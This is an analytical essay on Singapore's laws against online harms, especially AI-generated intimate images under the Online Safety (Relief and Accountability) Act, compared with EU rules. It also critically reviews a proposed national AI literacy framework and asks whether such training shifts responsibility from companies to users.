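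The newest law, the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, is meant to help victims. Parliament passed it on 5 November 2025, two weeks after IPS released the findings of Chew's survey (Lee, 2025, *Non-consensual sexual content, promotion of risky actions among severe online harms*), so the survey supported a bill the government had already prepared. The Act lists 13 categories of harm. Five have been in force since 29 June 2026: intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse, doxxing, online harassment and online stalking. The government is phasing in the other eight, including a general category for deepfakes and other inauthentic material.

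The Act created a Commissioner of Online Safety, supported by an Online Safety Commission. The Commissioner can order action from the person who posted harmful content, the administrator of a group or the platform. According to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026), ignoring an order is a criminal offence. Victims can also sue all three for breaching their duties under the Act. The Act should make urgent relief depend less on which judge hears the case. One lawyer interviewed for Chew's study said that some judges grant an expedited order over naked photographs online, while others ask whether anyone is going to die.

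### A photograph and a nude-image app

Suppose a man puts a colleague's holiday photograph through a nude-image app, makes four pictures and posts them in a chat group with 200 members.

The man has probably committed a crime. The Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2025 extends the definition of intimate images to generated ones and makes it an offence to produce them intentionally without consent. In *When a deepfake image becomes real harm* (The Straits Times, 2026), law lecturer Ben Chester Cheong thinks that someone who generates a fake nude of a classmate and shares it in a chat group may fall under the amended law. The new offence is close to the one Chew and his co-authors recommended, although prosecutors still have to prove that the man made the pictures intentionally.

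The app's developer faces less legal risk. None of the online harms laws described above bans the app itself, and the developer may be anonymous and abroad. Singapore's voluntary framework for generative AI asks developers to follow good safety practice, but it is useless against a developer whose product exists to make the abusive images.

The app store's duties mostly concern children. Under a 2025 code of practice, stores must keep inappropriate apps away from users under 18, and they had until the end of March 2026 to introduce age checks. The man is 34, so the checks won't stop him. The store can remove the app under its own policies, as Apple did with several such apps in April 2024. The authorities can also order stores to stop distributing a platform's app if the platform defies the Online Safety Commission, as Xinhua's *Singapore launches online safety commission to tackle digital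 abuse* (2026) reports. But that power is aimed at the service hosting the pictures, and the nude-image app doesn't host them.

The platform must take reasonable steps within a reasonable time once the victim sends it a formal notice. Certain large platforms must meet fixed deadlines unless they can show a court that doing so was unreasonable. These deadlines matter because platforms have been slow. Cheong cites an IMDA study that found they took about five days or more to act on valid reports. In a 2024 audit of X, AI-generated intimate images reported as copyright violations came down within about a day, but those reported as non-consensual nudity stayed up for more than three weeks.

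A victim of intimate image abuse can report directly to the Online Safety Commission, free of charge, while someone reporting harassment must first go to the platform and give it 24 hours. If she disagrees with the Commission's decision, she has 14 days to ask for a reconsideration and can then appeal to an independent panel for S$200. If she is considering a lawsuit but doesn't know who posted the pictures, she can ask the Commission to help identify the person.

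If she sues the man and wins, the court must award her at least S$5,000 per image, or at least S$20,000 for four. If he had made the pictures and kept them on his phone, she might get nothing. Two legal scholars at Singapore Management University, 李 and 吕 (2026), point out in *从深伪滥用谈网络尊重不容退让* that the right to sue arises only once someone circulates the image. They want the law to compensate victims when someone makes an image, too, which seems right, since the criminal law already treats making one as a wrong against the victim.

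The EU is stricter with the app maker. In May 2026 its legislators agreed to amend the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban is due to apply from 2 December 2026. It covers apps built for this purpose and systems sold without reasonable safeguards against it, so it could apply to a general tool like Grok. Separately, platforms must provide a way to report illegal content, and the largest must assess and reduce the risks their services create. For the man himself, EU law sets a lower minimum than Singapore's. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but only when someone makes them accessible to the public and they are likely to cause serious harm.

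### Whether targeted laws come too late

Laws aimed at specific harms usually arrive after people have been hurt. Participants in Chew's focus groups raised this problem and said it reduced their confidence in legislation. Mathilda Huang, a Singaporean content creator, found fake nudes of herself online in August 2023, almost three years before the Online Safety Commission opened. Even counted from the Sports School case, the wait was 19 months.

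The ban on election deepfakes was in force before the next general election, which shows that a targeted law can also be early. But this was an unusually easy case, since the ban covered one kind of content for a short period and the victims were candidates. The law for ordinary victims needed a new agency, new rights to sue and an appeal panel, which take longer to set up.

Once in force, a targeted law can work quickly. The Online Safety Commission received more than 500 reports in its first two months, and platforms resolved over 90 per cent of the cases it referred to them, according to Sardar (2026), in *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months*. This is encouraging after years of slow responses, although the figure does not measure how many people had already saved the pictures. Most of the reports concerned doxxing and harassment, so they are limited evidence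 about deepfakes.

Enforcement is weakest against people abroad. In AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026), the content creator Renae Cheng describes two years of AI-generated videos and death threats from a harasser overseas. The Commission can have the videos removed or blocked in Singapore, but prosecuting him would require help from the country where he lives. Chew's proposals for cross-border agreements would be most useful in cases like hers.

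The objection is strongest for the apps themselves. Takedown orders and damages help someone whose picture is already circulating, but a rule that kept undressing apps out of app stores would prevent some of the pictures from being made. Chew asked for such a rule in January 2025, and Singapore still largely leaves it to the stores to decide whether to offer these apps to adults.

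## AI literacy and the limits of individual responsibility

A rule that keeps undressing apps out of app stores protects even people who know nothing about AI. Chew also writes about what people should learn to do for themselves. In October 2024, days after the government launched its Smart Nation 2.0 digital plan, he tied the plan's success to skills ordinary people would use every day (Chew, 2024, *Four everyday AI competencies to make Singapore's Smart Nation 2.0 work*).

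MDDI's *Launch of Smart Nation 2* (2024) sets three goals for the plan: trust, growth and community. The first Smart Nation plan concentrated on building infrastructure and persuading people to use it. MDDI's *Smart Nation 2.0 Vision* includes teaching citizens to go online safely alongside a new online safety agency and a new law, so the government did not present education as sufficient on its own.

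Chew, Soon and Kaur describe these skills much more fully in their February 2026 working paper. They propose a single AI literacy framework for the general population, which schools, agencies and course providers could all use as a reference.

### The AI divide

Chew and colleagues start from the "AI divide", which Carter, Liu and Cantrell (2020) split into three levels:

- Access: whether people can get AI tools at all.
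- Ability: whether they can use the tools well.
- Outcomes: what they gain or lose as a result.

Closing the first gap can widen the others. A randomised trial cited in the working paper found that students learned more from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class, so pupils without a tutor may fall behind. But even if every pupil gets one, it may give worse feedback to pupils unlike the people in its training data.

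About 9.6 per cent of women's jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 3.5 per cent of men's. Another study found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 16 per cent. Chew and colleagues treat this as a reason to teach transferable skills. But it is weak evidence for teaching AI literacy, since young people tend to know AI better than older people do, and they may be losing work because employers can automate it.

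AI can also harm people who don't use it, for instance when a scammer uses it on them. The working paper reports that American losses from "AI-enabled elder fraud" rose from $840 million in 2019 to $4.9 billion in 2024. But these are FBI figures for all internet crime reported by people aged 60 and over, so they don't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

### Why use does not show competence

In 2025, 73 per cent of people in Singapore said they used AI regularly, the highest share among advanced economies. Chew and colleagues cite this figure from a global study by Gillespie and colleagues (2025), published by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, but caution that it does not show that users are equally competent. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about medicine doses every morning and believes every answer would count as a regular user.

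The working paper also reports that LinkedIn members added "AI literacy skills" to their profiles 177 per cent faster, but the list of those skills includes ChatGPT, Midjourney and other product names, so members may only be recording which tools they have tried.

In the May 2024 survey that Cayabyab and Trajano used to study support for regulation, 28.8 per cent of respondents said they had never used AI (Sagun Trajano, Seet and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore*). The other 71 per cent or so had used it at least once, close to the 73 per cent who said a year later that they used it regularly. Use probably grew in between, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the increase is unclear.

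Some of the 28.8 per cent had probably used AI without recognising it. Sagun Trajano and colleagues find this possibility more worrying because people who don't notice AI are easier to manipulate.

Their other results are more relevant to competence. People who used AI more often were more inclined to trust it to work ethically, whereas education best predicted whether people recognised its potential for harm. Using AI may therefore make people more comfortable with it without making them more careful, although people who already trust AI may also use it more.

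*AI misinformation and critical evaluation skills* (Koh, 2026) reports a July 2026 poll in which three in five professionals, managers, executives and technicians were not confident that they could identify AI-generated misinformation. Most of these workers are educated, so confidence may be even lower among everyone else. However, low confidence does not necessarily mean low skill. Earlier research in Singapore found that people who felt less vulnerable to falsehoods also felt less need to check them, so readers who doubt their own judgment may be less likely to be misled.

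A national average also hides large differences between groups. Laurel Teo (2026), in *To win the AI adoption race*, urged Singapore to pay attention to class and gender gaps. Institute of Policy Studies' *IPS Update* (2026) cites her evidence that 84 per cent of degree holders use AI chatbots, compared with 31 per cent of people with secondary education or below. She attributes unequal adoption partly to differences in time, confidence and social capital, meaning contacts who might show someone how to use a tool.

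A list of competences does little to address these causes. A cleaner who works two jobs may want to learn but have no free evening for a course. Sagun Trajano and colleagues recommend short, accessible courses for older and lower-income people under SkillsFuture, the national training programme. They also suggest training foreign workers, whom SkillsFuture typically does not cover.

### Gaps in existing programmes

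Singapore already has many AI courses, from chatbot workshops for seniors to apprenticeships for engineers. Chew and colleagues find them fragmented because agencies teach different skills to different groups, with no shared baseline and no clear progression from one course to the next.

To show this, they compared four national efforts with DigComp 3.0, the European Commission's five-area framework for digital skills. All four cover safety and how to find and judge information. Only the Ministry of Education's plan also covers communication, content creation and problem-solving with AI. Schoolchildren therefore get the broadest teaching, while the programmes for the general public mostly explain how to find information and avoid danger.

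The gap for adults is smaller than the comparison of four programmes suggests, because it did not include SkillsFuture for the Digital Workplace, which gives workers hands-on practice with AI. The comparison also gives little information about how deeply each programme covers a topic. The Cyber Security Agency's student programme counts as covering both information and safety, although its AI material is about deepfakes. Chew and colleagues infer from such differences that learners end up unevenly prepared, which is plausible, but they did not measure what learners knew.

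### The nine components and one course

The proposed framework has nine components, numbered from 0 to 8. The first seven update a digital literacy framework that Chew and Soon published in 2021, and the last two are new. Chew and colleagues compare the proposed framework with three commercial courses. The table shows the comparison with one of these, Certiport's Generative AI Foundations, which is for complete beginners.

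| Component | What people should be able to do | In the Certiport course? |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Foundations | Operate devices and software, write basic prompts, understand simple AI output | Yes |
| 1. Information | Search well, judge credibility, combine key ideas | Yes |
| 2. Safety | Protect data and devices, use AI responsibly, know its risks and environmental impact | Yes |
| 3. Communication and collaboration | Work with others, take part in society, assert their rights, manage their online identity | No |
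| 4. Content creation and computational thinking | Make and edit content with AI, respect copyright, write and test prompts or code | Yes |
| 5. Problem-solving | Match AI tools to needs, fix problems, improve processes, keep up with changes | No |
| 6. Career-related competences | Operate specialised AI tools and assess their output in a given field | No |
| 7. Contextual competences | Think critically, solve problems, adapt, recognise ethical issues, keep learning | No |
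| 8. Ethics | Apply principles such as fairness, spot bias, decide whether to trust or override an output | Yes |

Suppose the recruiter from the hiring example takes this course. She learns to improve a prompt, check whether an answer is accurate, and recognise bias in generated text. She also learns why data privacy matters, which might stop her from pasting applicants' CVs into a public chatbot. This is useful for a beginner.

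But the course is about generative AI, and her main AI tool is a program that ranks people. The course does not teach her how to interpret an applicant's score of 62, or when a strong career record should outweigh it. Those skills belong to components 6 and 7. Chew and colleagues recommend teaching AI more broadly than generative AI, and her case is a good reason to do so.

The other two courses cover less of the framework. The artificial intelligence module from ICDL, an international digital skills certifier, covers safety and ethics. Microsoft's AI Fluency path covers information, content creation and ethics. None of the three courses has an entry for components 3, 5, 6 or 7.

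Some of the matching in the grid is debatable. A Microsoft lesson on milestones in AI history counts towards information skills, while another on how AI affects jobs in finance and healthcare does not count towards career skills. Still, the courses contain little about asserting one's rights, unless one marks generously.

The framework's components overlap. Ethics appears in components 2, 7 and 8, and problem-solving in 5 and 7. The career component is a single sentence, although the working paper argues for it over several pages. More seriously, the paper criticises existing programmes for lacking clear progression, but its own list does not say what a beginner and an advanced learner should each be able to do, so a course provider could claim to cover all nine components after an afternoon's teaching.

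### Testing and adoption

Chew and colleagues do not report testing the framework on learners or name any agency that has adopted it. Their comparison shows which topics appear in a syllabus. Researchers could test whether teaching those topics works by giving office workers ten chatbot answers, three of them wrong, and checking whether those who had taken a course caught more of the errors than those on the waiting list.

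Government policy has since moved in a similar direction. The Online Citizen's *Singapore to embed baseline AI skills across all higher education courses* (2026) reports that students in all institutes of higher learning will have opportunities to develop AI skills within their disciplines from the 2027 academic year. Germaine Wong's *Exercising human judgement and responsibility with AI a key skill* (2026) reports that Singapore's Skills and Workforce Development Agency identified knowing when to trust or question AI as a vital skill for workers in November 2026.

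The first of these resembles component 6, and the second resembles components 7 and 8. But UNESCO and the OECD had already recommended much the same skills, so the resemblance is not evidence that the government took them from Chew's framework.

### Who carries the burden

Even if the courses work, they could shift responsibility from companies to users. When a chatbot gives bad advice, its developer could blame the customer for not checking the advice. Some of the framework's wording makes this easier. The framework expects people to take measures to ensure that others collect, share and delete their data only with their informed consent, and to help reduce AI's environmental impact. A user can refuse a permission or send fewer prompts, but the company controls what happens on its servers and how it powers them.

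Chew and colleagues anticipate this objection. They write that the framework does not replace regulation or institutional accountability but only clarifies "what individuals can reasonably be equipped to do". They also say that AI literacy cannot by itself resolve structural inequalities. Chew's other work supports this reply, since he has called for penalties against platforms and developers that enable deepfake abuse.

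The reply makes their intention clear, but the framework could still be used in the way critics fear. Like Chew's commentary on online harms, the working paper says that institutions, platforms and policymakers share responsibility, but it does not specify what each must do. A ministry could teach all nine components, leave every company's duties voluntary and still claim to be following the paper.

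Whether the burden on users is fair depends on what they can check. No regulator can read every chatbot answer, but an accountant who asks a chatbot for a total can add up the figures herself, so it makes sense to teach her to check.

The working paper cites the biometrics company iProov to suggest that older people struggle with AI-enabled harms because they have low AI literacy. Yet iProov claimed in the headline of its announcement that only 0.1 per cent of people can accurately detect deepfakes. The company sells identity checks, so it has an interest in an alarming figure, but if the true figure is anywhere near that, examining images more carefully won't protect young people either.

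The Cyber Security Agency advises people to assess the message, analyse the sound and images, and authenticate the content with tools. The first step will probably stay useful the longest, because an urgent demand for money is suspicious however convincing the voice is. Beyond that, people depend on banks and platforms to stop scams before anyone has to judge them.

Employers also control much of what a trained worker can do. In *Workers shouldn't have to figure out AI on their own*, Trevor Yu (2026) argues that a national AI strategy will bring real change for employees only if work is redesigned job by job. A course might teach the recruiter to question the program's ranking, but she would still need time to read some of the 870 CVs below the cut-off, and her employer decides whether she gets that time.
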